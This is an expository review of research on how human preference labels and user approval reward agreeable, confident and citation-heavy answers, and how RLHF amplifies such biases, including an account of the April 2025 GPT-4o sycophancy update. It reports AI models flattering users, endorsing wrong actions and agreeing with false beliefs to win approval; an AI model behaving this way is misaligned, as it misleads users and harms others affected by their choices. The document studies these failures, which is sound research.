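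### What askers wrote about their choices

Askers on Yahoo! Answers could leave a comment when they chose a best answer. Kim, Oh and Oh (2007) sampled 1,200 of these comments in *Best-answer selection criteria in a social Q&A site*, and 465 (39%) gave a specific reason for the choice. The researchers sorted the reasons into seven classes, including content, usefulness, information source and "socio-emotional value".

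Adamic and colleagues report the result as 17% for content, such as accuracy and detail, and 33% for socio-emotional value, which includes agreement, affect and emotional support. They cite a paper on network analysis software for these figures, apparently by mistake, but their description fits the study by Kim and colleagues, which they cite elsewhere. In the abstract of that study, Kim and colleagues call socio-emotional value "particularly prominent", especially when people asked for opinions and suggestions, but give no percentages.

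If the percentages refer to the 465 comments with reasons, about 153 comments mentioned socio-emotional value, or 13% of the full sample. Agreement could account for most of these or hardly any, because a comment like "exactly what I think" and one like "thanks, I feel better now" would both count towards the 33%.

Kim and Oh (2009), in *Users' relevance criteria for evaluating answers in a social Q&A site*, coded 2,140 comments from December 2007 into 23 criteria. The importance of each criterion varied by topic, with socio-emotional criteria popular in discussion categories, content in subject-specific categories, and usefulness in self-help categories. Worrall and Oh report that in a follow-up on health questions, usefulness came first and socio-emotional value a close second. The most common single criterion in the follow-up was whether the asker could carry out the suggested solution.

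These comments are weak evidence about what caused a choice. Kim and Oh state that they assume the comments reflect askers' reasons, but people may not know what influenced them. The students in Matthews's experiment, for example, almost never mentioned the cues that swayed them. A comment is also a message to the person who helped, so an asker might choose an answer for its accuracy and then politely thank its author for being kind.

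Another problem is that the comments describe only winning answers. If the losing answers were just as supportive, support doesn't explain the choice. Many askers also wanted opinions or comfort, and choosing a comforting answer isn't a mistake for someone who wanted comfort. These data do not isolate agreement with the asker. Isolating it would require comparing answers that are equally accurate and kind but differ in whether they take the asker's side.

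In a survey of 75 Yahoo! Answers users, however, social and emotional support was rated lowest of six things they expected from answers. Choi, Kitzie and Shah report in *Investigating motivations and expectations of asking a question in social QandA* that it averaged 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.01 for accurate and complete information and 3.32 for verification of the users' own beliefs or knowledge.

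People may overstate their interest in accuracy because it sounds sensible. Ratings for emotional support also varied more than the others, so a minority may want it a great deal. The verification score is hard to interpret because someone checking a belief may want confirmation or may want to know if they are wrong.

### Hope and tone in chosen answers

*Sexual health information-seeking behavior on a social media site* (Yi, 2018) compared chosen answers with rejected ones in a set of 480, which avoids the problem of looking only at chosen answers. The best answers were more likely to contain empathy and optimistic information, but also more likely to mention risks, so askers were not simply avoiding bad news.

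Bae and Yi (2019), in *Identification and Comparison of the Persuasive Elements Present in "Best Answers"*, describe research in which people with eating disorders chose hopeful answers over objective but bleak ones. They also cite their earlier finding that pessimistic information on Yahoo! Answers was more common in answers that askers had not chosen.

A preference for hope differs from a preference for agreement, and the two can conflict. If someone is convinced that a rash is serious but chooses a reassuring answer, they have picked one that contradicts them. The reassuring answer may also be correct.

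Tone can affect how accurate an answer seems. One of Kim's interviewees had asked about travelling in a foreign country and received two answers. The first was grumpy and came from someone who claimed to live there. The second came from someone who had visited and linked to websites the asker knew. The asker trusted the second mainly for its links, but the first answer's tone also counted against it. Kim reports that humour, politeness and emotional support could likewise make an answerer seem more credible. In such cases the asker treats kindness as a sign of accuracy, even though a kind answer about visas or train times is no more likely to be correct.

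### Agreement in human preference labels

Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether preference labels favour answers that agree with the user. They ran a regression on existing human preference data to estimate how well different features of an answer predicted people's choices. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), answers that matched the user's views were more likely to be chosen. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites the same work as evidence that people can prefer answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful.

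Answers that agree with the user can win more often even if labellers have no bias toward agreement. Suppose users are right on 80 of 100 claims, and labellers always choose the more accurate answer. If one answer in each pair agrees with the user and the other disagrees, the agreeing answer wins 80 times. To test for a preference for agreement itself, researchers can separate cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong.

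Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used three sets of human choices. Arena's voters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set, paid workers chose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. In Community Alignment, people in five countries chose among four answers, and the researchers converted these choices into pairs.

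An AI grader scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user's claim) to 6 (explicitly endorses it) and judged whether the claim was valid. In a check of 299 examples, the grader's verdict on whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched the majority verdict of three researchers 92% of the time.

| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | More agreeable answer's win rate, ties excluded |
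|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often the more agreeable answer won. A win rate of 59% corresponds to about 0.36 points in the Bradley–Terry formula. The preference for agreeable answers was therefore similar in HH-RLHF and Arena, and almost absent in Community Alignment. These figures do not adjust for length or other cues, so they could overstate or understate the effect of agreement.

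The results are more informative when split by kind of claim. Each figure below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
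| Contested, about facts | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. That describes HH-RLHF and Community Alignment reasonably well. On Arena, however, the largest gap in the table is for invalid claims about morals or relationships, where agreement is least justified. The researchers required only 100 examples for each figure. If the Arena figure rests on little more than that, its margin of error is about 13 points either way. The preference would still be real, but we could not tell whether it was stronger than for valid claims.

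Arena's voters are also the closest to askers, since they wrote the prompts themselves. Their preference for agreement rose from 7.8 points when the claim had low stakes to 16.3 when it had high stakes. Among the HH-RLHF workers, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Perhaps people become more careful when a stranger has a lot at stake, but more defensive when they do themselves. The data sets contain different questions and answers, though, so the comparison can't establish this.

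Labellers may reward emotional support more consistently than agreement. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference data sets. Preferred answers contained more indirect language and more emotional validation (such as "I'm sorry, that sounds hard") than rejected ones, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the situation. However, 99 of the requests came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rather than people rated the answers.

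Chen, Zheng and Zhu found no sign in PRISM that people favoured answers resembling their self-descriptions. The association between resemblance and ratings was −0.01, while length had the strongest association of any feature they measured. But a self-description may not mention the user's opinion on the question they asked, so this is only a loose test of agreement.

### Experiments with agreeable chatbots

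*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The paper also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models took the poster's side in 51% of cases where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong.

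They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a single reply. This was either GPT-4o's original sycophantic reply, which took the poster's side, or a version the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite in the same style to reach the forum's verdict. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either justified or condemned their behaviour.

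In both the first imagined-conflict experiment and the live-conversation experiment in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality on average. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Sycophantic replies made them surer that they were in the right, by 62% in the imagined conflicts and 25% in the live conversations, and less willing to apologise or make amends.

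The imagined conflicts are the better test of whether people reward *unwarranted* agreement, because they had an outside verdict. But that verdict came from the forum's top comment, which may have gained some of its votes because it was posted early or appeared high on the page. In the live experiment, the researchers told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever they were. Some participants had probably behaved well and had good reason to rate that chatbot low.

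The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies, which helps to separate agreement from warmth. In the preprint's regression, agreement raised people's willingness to use the model again by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when the reply sounded machine-like, but by only about 0.3 when it sounded like a close friend. A warm tone may therefore reduce the penalty for disagreeing, but the difference was barely statistically significant and needs to be replicated.

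Naveed and Fain compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One put accuracy ahead of agreement, two were sycophantic to different degrees, and the last had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions such as whether a four-day working week should be standard. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

Participants did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly better than the ordinary version, but they found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Yet in a separate test where a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version was correct 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one.

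This suggests that people penalise disagreement more than they reward extra flattery. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one test, which may have left little room for more agreement to matter. But each study had only about 50 people per version, which may have been too few to detect a modest preference for the sycophantic ones.

Participants in these experiments rated one AI system each, whereas labellers usually compare answers. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) includes a task closer to labelling, in which 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to continue with. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood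 them best, but they were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. If a developer recorded these choices simply as "better", the labels would not distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that it had trained partly on users' approval. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by April 27, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version the next day.

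The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can favour more agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

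OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released it largely because of this response, and later called that the wrong decision.

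The trial was not an independent check on the thumbs data, because OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model, all of which can reward agreement. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in a trial that counts thumbs-ups. A larger trial would have had the same bias, so it would only have made the company more confident in its mistake.

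The episode is good evidence that a developer can misread user approval, but it doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish how often users approved of agreeable answers, or test the update with the thumbs signal removed.

### When favouring agreement is a mistake

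Choosing an answer that agrees with the user is correct when the user is right, so *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical analysis, defines a sycophantic failure as agreement with a *false* stance.

One way to detect bias on a factual question is to reverse the user's opinion and keep everything else the same. Suppose a tenant asks whether a lease lets the landlord keep the deposit, and says they expect it doesn't. Labellers compare an answer that says yes with one that says no. Other labellers then compare the same two answers, with the same lease, but with a tenant who expects the landlord to be entitled to the money. If the preferred answer changes, the labellers are responding to the tenant's opinion. The test doesn't work for matters of taste. If someone asks which of two sofas to buy and mentions preferring the green one, that preference is a good reason to recommend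 it.

Emotional support needs different treatment, because removing it can make an answer worse. *FIGS* (2026), a test designed to measure sycophancy without penalising empathy, included cold replies written to score as low as possible on *ELEPHANT*'s measures of sycophancy. These replies passed *ELEPHANT*, but most failed *FIGS*'s measure of whether a reply gives an appropriate amount of validation. If a grieving person prefers a warm reply to a cold one with the same information, developers should not treat that preference as an error.

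Advice about conflicts is harder to judge, because it affects people other than the asker. Someone who wants to hear that they were right may be happy with a reply that agrees, even on reflection, while the friend who deserved an apology doesn't get one. Cheng and colleagues found that their sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view. The asker is a good judge of whether a reply was comforting, but has no special authority on whether it was fair to the friend.

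Many askers might change their choice if they knew how the reply was produced. In the same experiments, participants mentioned objectivity about as often when describing the sycophantic AI as the other one, so some seem to have mistaken its approval for an independent opinion. After the live conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI's stance had been set in advance. A second rating at that point would have shown how many still preferred the agreeable reply.

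## Expressed confidence and hedging

An answer can win an asker's trust by agreeing with them or by sounding sure. Suppose someone asks why their laptop keeps shutting down, and one person replies "It's definitely the battery" while another replies "I'm not sure, but it could be the battery". Both answers suggest the same cause, but they differ in expressed confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds. A hedge is a word or phrase that softens a claim, such as "maybe" or "not sure".

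Whether an asker should favour the confident answer depends on calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When well-calibrated people say they are 90% sure, they are right about 90% of the time. Suppose that on some site, answers containing "definitely" are right 90% of the time and answers containing "not sure" are right 60% of the time. An asker who cannot check either answer is better off picking the one with "definitely". But if a chatbot writes "definitely" in every answer and is right 75% of the time, the word does not help the asker tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and a preference for it is a bias.

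A hedge can also make an answer better. If two answers give the same wrong advice, the hedged one does less harm because the reader is more likely to check it.

### Doubt and politeness

Some hedges express doubt, as in "I'm not sure this will work", while others are mainly polite. Someone who writes "I think this should work" above ten lines of tested code may have no doubt that it works.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in Stack Exchange posts from a collection of text used to train language models. "I'm sure" and "It must be" were less common in answers (104 uses per million words) than in questions (280), while "It could be" and "Maybe it's" were more common in answers (436) than in questions (222).

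Answerers therefore sounded less certain than askers. When Zhou and colleagues read a sample by hand, they found that answerers often used "I think" to give instructions or corrections politely, while askers often used "I'm sure" to admit ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error". A program that counts these phrases would score the asker as confident and the answerer as doubtful. However, the study compares answers with questions, so it doesn't show which answers askers prefer.

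### Hedges in best answers and popular posts

Su, Chen and Huang (2010, *Incorporate Credibility into Context for the Best Social Media Answers*) tested whether words about certainty and sources could identify the best answers on Yahoo! Answers. They took 10,000 questions with 83,586 answers and discarded losing answers until there were about as many losing answers as best ones. A classifier that used 57 words and phrases, such as "definitely", "not sure" and "heard", was correct 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adamic and colleagues reached about 62% with length alone, although on different questions.

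The weak result may be partly due to the method, since the same classifier scored only 50.2% when it used every word in the answers. The 57 features also added little to other information. They raised the accuracy of a model based on word pairs and relevance to the question from 58.8% to 59.8%. These accuracies are recalculated from other columns in the table of combined results, because its columns for accuracy and F1 (another performance measure) appear to be swapped.

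Su and colleagues expected doubt to count against an answer, but they do not report whether it did. Their features mix "certainly" with "doubtful" and with everyday verbs such as "can", so the 53% could come from askers who like confidence, askers who like caution, or some of each.

Users of one software company's support forum seem to have favoured cautious posts. Mamani Sanchez and Vogel (2013), in *IMHO*, searched 172,253 of the forum's posts for hedges and compared the "kudos" that users had given them. Posts with no hedges received the fewest kudos on average, but the differences were small, with all group averages between roughly 1.4 and 1.6. These averages cover only posts that received kudos, so they do not show whether hedging makes a post more likely to receive any.

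Length could explain this result. The average post had about six sentences, and a longer post is more likely to contain a hedge. If each sentence has a 15% chance of containing one, a two-sentence post will contain a hedge 28% of the time and a twelve-sentence post 86% of the time. The posts without hedges would then be mostly short ones, which may earn fewer kudos because they offer less help. One of the study's four measures divides the number of hedges by the number of words, but this only re-sorts the posts that have hedges and doesn't change which posts have none.

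Expertise could also explain the link between hedging and kudos. Ranked users, including the "gurus" at the top, had the highest share of posts whose only hedges were first-person phrases such as "I think". These users may earn kudos because their solutions work, and hedge because they are polite. Rank also depends partly on past kudos, so their posts would be expected to do well. Comparing hedged and unhedged posts of similar length by the same author would be a fairer test.

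The only one of these studies to examine accepted answers directly found no clear effect of hedging. Fu (2025), in *Enhancing vaccine communication in social Q&A*, analysed 875 answers to 511 vaccine questions on Medical Sciences, a Stack Exchange site. Each extra hedging term was associated with 7% lower odds of acceptance, but the margin of error runs from about 16% lower to 3% higher. The regression also did not control for answer length. Longer answers contain more hedges and tend to be accepted more often, which could hide a penalty for hedging. Some of the hedges were probably signs of a careful answer, because an honest answer about a vaccine's risks often needs words like "possibly".

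### When researchers vary the confidence

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of knowledge. Oba and Berger, in *How Hedges Impact Persuasion*, cite earlier findings that people prefer more confident financial advisers and find confident eyewitnesses more credible. Results on hedges had been less consistent, since hedges weakened a message in some experiments and had no effect in others. Oba and Berger suspected that the results varied because researchers had grouped different hedges together.

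In two of the experiments, participants chose which of two articles to read after seeing a comment, supposedly from an earlier participant, that recommended the longer one. Only the wording of the comment varied.

| Experiment | Comment | Chose the recommended article |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "This will be a great article" | 63% |
| 1 | "I believe this will be a great article" | 63% |
| 1 | "I guess this will be a great article" | 20% |
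| 2 | "This will be a great article" | 68% |
| 2 | "Looks to me like this will be a great article" | 63% |
| 2 | "Looks like this will be a great article" | 44% |

"I guess" carried a large penalty, while "I believe" seemed to carry none. Each version had only about 37 readers, so the experiment could have missed a penalty of up to about 20 points for "I believe". Even so, the gap between the two hedges is large enough to explain why a simple count of hedges on a website shows so little, since the count averages phrases that put people off with phrases they barely notice.

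The effect of confident wording also depends on the speaker. In another experiment, people considering a used car were more persuaded by "almost certainly" than by "it feels like" when the speaker was a mechanic they trusted, but the wording made no difference when the speaker knew little about cars. Expressed confidence may therefore have more influence when people regard a chatbot as an expert on the subject.

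These experiments measure persuasion, and the advice in them was neither right nor wrong. *When Confidence and Competence Collide* (Fu, Lee and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2017) offers evidence about errors from an online geography game in which teams tried to work out where a set of street-level photographs came from. Each player first guessed alone and stated whether they knew the continent, country or region. The team then discussed the photographs and agreed on one location.

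When two players' guesses were equally accurate, the more confident player tended to have more influence on the team's choice (correlation 0.21). In 227 teams, the player with the worst guess was more confident than the player with the best. Of these teams, 37% ended up further from the truth than their members' average guess, compared with 26% of the other teams.

The researchers recorded the players' confidence but did not control it. Confident players also raised more ideas in the discussion, so they may have won arguments by pointing out more clues. The players' word choices are another reason to be cautious about using hedge counts to measure confidence. Among equally accurate teammates, "probably", "maybe" and "might" were signs of the *more* confident player, while "guess" was a sign of the less confident one.

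Confidence seems to matter less when people can see how often an adviser is right. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin on trust in AI predictions. A model's stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether it was correct, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Labellers rarely see how accurate a model has been, because they usually judge unnamed models and seldom learn which answers were wrong.

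### Confident answers from AI models

Assertive writing can make errors harder to catch. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to answer either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty, and hid these instructions from the crowdworkers who checked the answers. The researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was widest for assertive answers.

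Crowdworkers thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers had designed the experiment and were not neutral judges, but it is hard to see how that alone would reverse the result.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the cause is unclear, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. The cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and raters penalized refusals more than any other fault.

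These models are long obsolete, but the concern about labels remained. In 2024, Kaitlyn Zhou, who led the Stack Exchange study, and other co-authors argued that RLHF can penalise expressions of uncertainty and so encourage overconfident answers, according to Poelitz and colleagues. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extended the concern beyond English. Three annotators per language classified how GPT-4o expressed certainty, and their agreement was only fair or moderate. Labellers may therefore disagree about how sure the same sentence sounds.

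Poelitz and colleagues ran their own experiment, published in September 2026, to test whether hedges help people reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks one from 24 similar pieces. The person cannot see which piece the model has placed. The 210 participants took that person's role and decided whether to accept each move or step in, for example by undoing it. The model picked the right piece only about 36% of the time.

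| What participants saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The same, with hedges wherever the model was uncertain | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and the board itself | 65% | 30% |

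With only the original messages, participants could not tell right moves from wrong ones. The precise descriptions helped, and hedges helped further. Participants accepted 34% of the wrong moves that the researchers hedged, down from 59% with the description alone. Acceptance of correct moves fell only from 79% to 74%, which could be chance. Participants also accepted fewer of the wrong moves that carried no hedge (37%, down from 51%), perhaps because seeing hedges on other moves led them to read all the descriptions more closely.

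But the researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed these hedges, and a real system would not. In the fourth version, hedges appeared when the model's estimates were highly uncertain. They fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones, so 69% of the hedged moves were wrong, compared with about 64% of all moves. The hedges gave people almost no information about which moves were wrong, yet acceptance of the 13 correct moves fell from 87% to 49%. That estimate is rough because it rests on so few moves, but it shows how misplaced doubt can lead people to reject good answers.

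This makes it harder to decide whether a labeller who avoids hedged answers is biased. Avoiding them is sensible if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong, but if it hedges almost at random, the labeller rejects good answers for no reason. A labeller who sees only two answers to one question cannot tell which kind of model wrote them.

The experiment also differs from labelling because participants judged one message at a time and decided what to do about it. A hedge on a wrong answer helps if it keeps someone from acting on that answer. But if the same person later compares it with an unhedged answer containing the same mistake, they may choose the unhedged one, and the label would then penalize the model for a useful warning.

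### Citations as a sign of authority

A citation can also make an answer seem trustworthy. It improves the answer if it supports the claim and lets the reader check it, but someone who sees only that a link exists may trust the answer more without knowing whether the source supports it.

On the vaccine site, Fu found that each additional data source was associated with 31% higher odds of acceptance, and each research citation with 20% higher odds. Mentions of health authorities were associated with 17% higher odds, but this estimate narrowly missed statistical significance. The regression did not control for answer length, so some of these associations may reflect longer and more thorough answers.

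Chatbot users show a similar preference. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a version of Arena for AI models that search the web. Answers with more citations won more often. The coefficient was 0.209, which means that a one-unit lead in citations on the study's normalised scale raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. The same lead in length raises it to 58%.

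The researchers then had a language model check whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so voters rewarded the two almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway people. For this reason, they hid citations when they tested a search model on the ordinary version of Arena.

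Their data are correlational, and "irrelevant" is a broad category that includes pages on a related subject and claims that go slightly beyond their source, which a voter might still find useful. Longer answers also have room for more citations of both kinds.

Researchers judging scientific answers seem to be more selective about citations. *SciArena* (2025), a similar site for questions about scientific literature, found a much weaker preference for citation-rich answers than *Search Arena* did, and a clear preference for citations that supported the text. However, *OmniScientist* (2025) reports that in its own votes on scientific answers, those with more citations consistently scored higher and often beat answers that discussed a few important papers in more depth.

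Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of *SciArena*'s comparisons with length and several other features held fixed. An answer with a one-standard-deviation lead in number of citations was 3.5 points less likely to win. A similar lead in diversity, or how evenly the citations were spread over different sources, was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance of winning.

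The negative result for the number of citations may reflect researchers' dislike of seeing the same papers cited repeatedly, rather than a preference for fewer sources. With diversity held fixed, extra citations are largely repeats. For example, an answer that cites ten papers twice each has the same diversity as one that cites them once each, but twice as many citations. The result is therefore compatible with a preference for more sources on *Search Arena*.

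Hou and colleagues found the same pattern in a much smaller set of 169 comparisons judged by people with PhD-level training. These judges also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list, by about 10 points per standard deviation. The study's four AI judges, which could not open the sources, showed no comparable penalty. In both data sets, the human judges knew the subject and could open the cited sources. Their expertise or their access to the sources could explain why they were harder to impress than *Search Arena*'s voters, but no study here varies the two separately.

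### What carries over from the sites

The sites provide better evidence about citations than about confidence. Askers on the vaccine site and voters on *Search Arena* both judged answers to their own questions, and both favoured answers with more citations. The site records contain no comparable evidence that expressing doubt could cut acceptance by 25 points, or that assertive writing could hide factual errors.

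The gap exists partly because the site studies counted polite hedges together with real doubt. The situations also differ. Askers who can test a fix may find that a confident answer is wrong, and its author may lose reputation, so people have some reason not to sound surer than they are. Labellers usually lack that protection, so the small effects on the sites are a poor reason to expect small effects in preference labels.

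Site records could still provide a better test. Several people often post the same solution to one question, some with "this will fix it" and others with "not sure, but try this". A researcher could collect such pairs, have experts check whether the solution works, and adjust for length and posting order. If askers prefer the confident version just as strongly when the solution is wrong, they are rewarding the tone.

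## What training does with biased labels

A labeller who prefers long, agreeable or confident answers affects one comparison at a time. Training combines thousands of comparisons into one model, which may then show the same bias far more often than the labellers did. How much more often depends mainly on how strongly the developer optimises the model for high reward.

### How a small bias grows

Preference fine-tuning starts from an existing language model, the reference model. Developers want answers with a high reward, but a model trained for reward alone can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score well. They therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For each prompt, training looks for the answer probabilities π that maximise

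average reward − β × KL(π, reference)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π / reference) over the answers the trained model writes. It is zero when the trained and reference models behave identically and grows as they become more different. β sets the size of the penalty for a given KL, so a low β lets the model move further from the reference for the same reward.

Apart from a constant, the whole expression equals −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to reference × exp(reward / β). A divergence is never negative, so the best π is the one that brings it to zero:

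π(answer) ∝ reference(answer) × exp(reward / β)

DPO aims for the same optimum.

Suppose labellers compare pairs of equally good answers, one long and one short, and choose the long one 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the long answer ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41 extra points. If the reference model writes long and short answers equally often, the trained model's odds of writing a long one are 1.5 to the power 1/β.

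| β | Odds of a long answer | Share of long answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98% |

At β = 1, the model matches the labellers' 60%. A lower β exaggerates their preference, and a higher β weakens it. These values mean little outside the example, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

The example assumes that the reward model learned the gap of 0.41 exactly, that the answers differ only in length, and that training reaches the optimum, though real training usually stops short of it. The result also depends on how often the reference model wrote long answers. If it wrote them only 1% of the time, the same training at β = 0.1 would raise their share to 37%.

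Training also magnifies real differences in quality, so the result depends on whether quality or the cue has the stronger effect. In an earlier invented pair, the longer answer was worse by 0.5 points but gained 0.8 for its length, and people chose it 57% of the time. At β = 0.1, a model that started with an even split would write it 95% of the time. If length added only 0.4 points, people would still choose it 48% of the time, but the trained model would write it only 27%. A modest reduction in labeller bias can therefore make a large difference after training.

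### When training increases sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* applies this formula to users who state a false belief. Some of the reference model's answers agree with the user, and the rest correct them. If p is the share that agree, training changes this share by

p(1 − p) × (m_agree − m_correct) / Z

Here m_agree is the average of exp(reward / β) among agreeing answers, m_correct is the same average among correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. (The paper defines β the other way up, so a high value there means strong training.)

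The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user, so training has little sycophancy to amplify. Otherwise, sycophancy rises if m_agree is larger than m_correct. With gentle training, this usually means that agreeing answers have the higher average reward. With strong training, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others.

Suppose every correcting answer gets a reward of 1. Among agreeing answers, 95% get 0 and 5% are charming enough to get 3, so the average is only 0.15. If the reference model agrees half the time, training at β = 1 lowers that to 42%, but training at β = 0.5 raises it to 74%. A developer who tested only the gentler setting, β = 1, would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy.

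The paper then traces the reward gap to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create the gap, and it depends on the average log-odds that agreement wins, not on how often agreement wins. If agreement wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten such pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the false belief is dangerous, it wins 54% of comparisons overall. Yet the average log-odds are slightly negative (−0.09), so the reward model favours correction on average. This result assumes that people's choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula. If they fit it poorly, the conclusion is safe only if the bias is larger than the misfit.

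To see how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the suggestion and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The models usually favoured correction, but agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

They also tested best-of-N, a method in which a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Raising N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. A model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it, and OpenAI reported that its GPT-4o update increased sycophancy too.

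The experiment supports the theory's account of amplification better than its account of where the bias comes from. A reward model might score a wrong answer above the right one because labellers liked agreement, or because the model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Scoring the same answers with a neutral version of each question would help distinguish between these explanations.

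The researchers also conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt labels the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief. If so, labels from people who resemble askers would produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent judges. The researchers do not test this, and the Arena votes on invalid moral claims cannot settle it because Arena differs from the other data sets in too many ways.

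### Turning votes and acceptance into labels

AI developers have trained models on Stack Exchange choices since at least 2021. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, converted the site's public records into 5.8 million training pairs. They rated each answer by the formula

rating = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted it

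and gave answers with negative votes a rating of −1. They then paired answers to the same question that had different ratings.

Adding 1 to a base-2 logarithm is the same as doubling the number inside it, so before rounding, acceptance turns v votes into the equivalent of 2v + 1. Acceptance is therefore worth one vote to an answer with none, 8 to an answer with 7, and 64 to an answer with 63.

*WorldPM*, a later project from Alibaba's Qwen team, used a different rule that counts acceptance as one extra upvote:

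| Votes for the accepted answer | Votes a rival needs to tie, 2021 rule | Votes a rival needs to tie, *WorldPM* rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2–4 | 2 |
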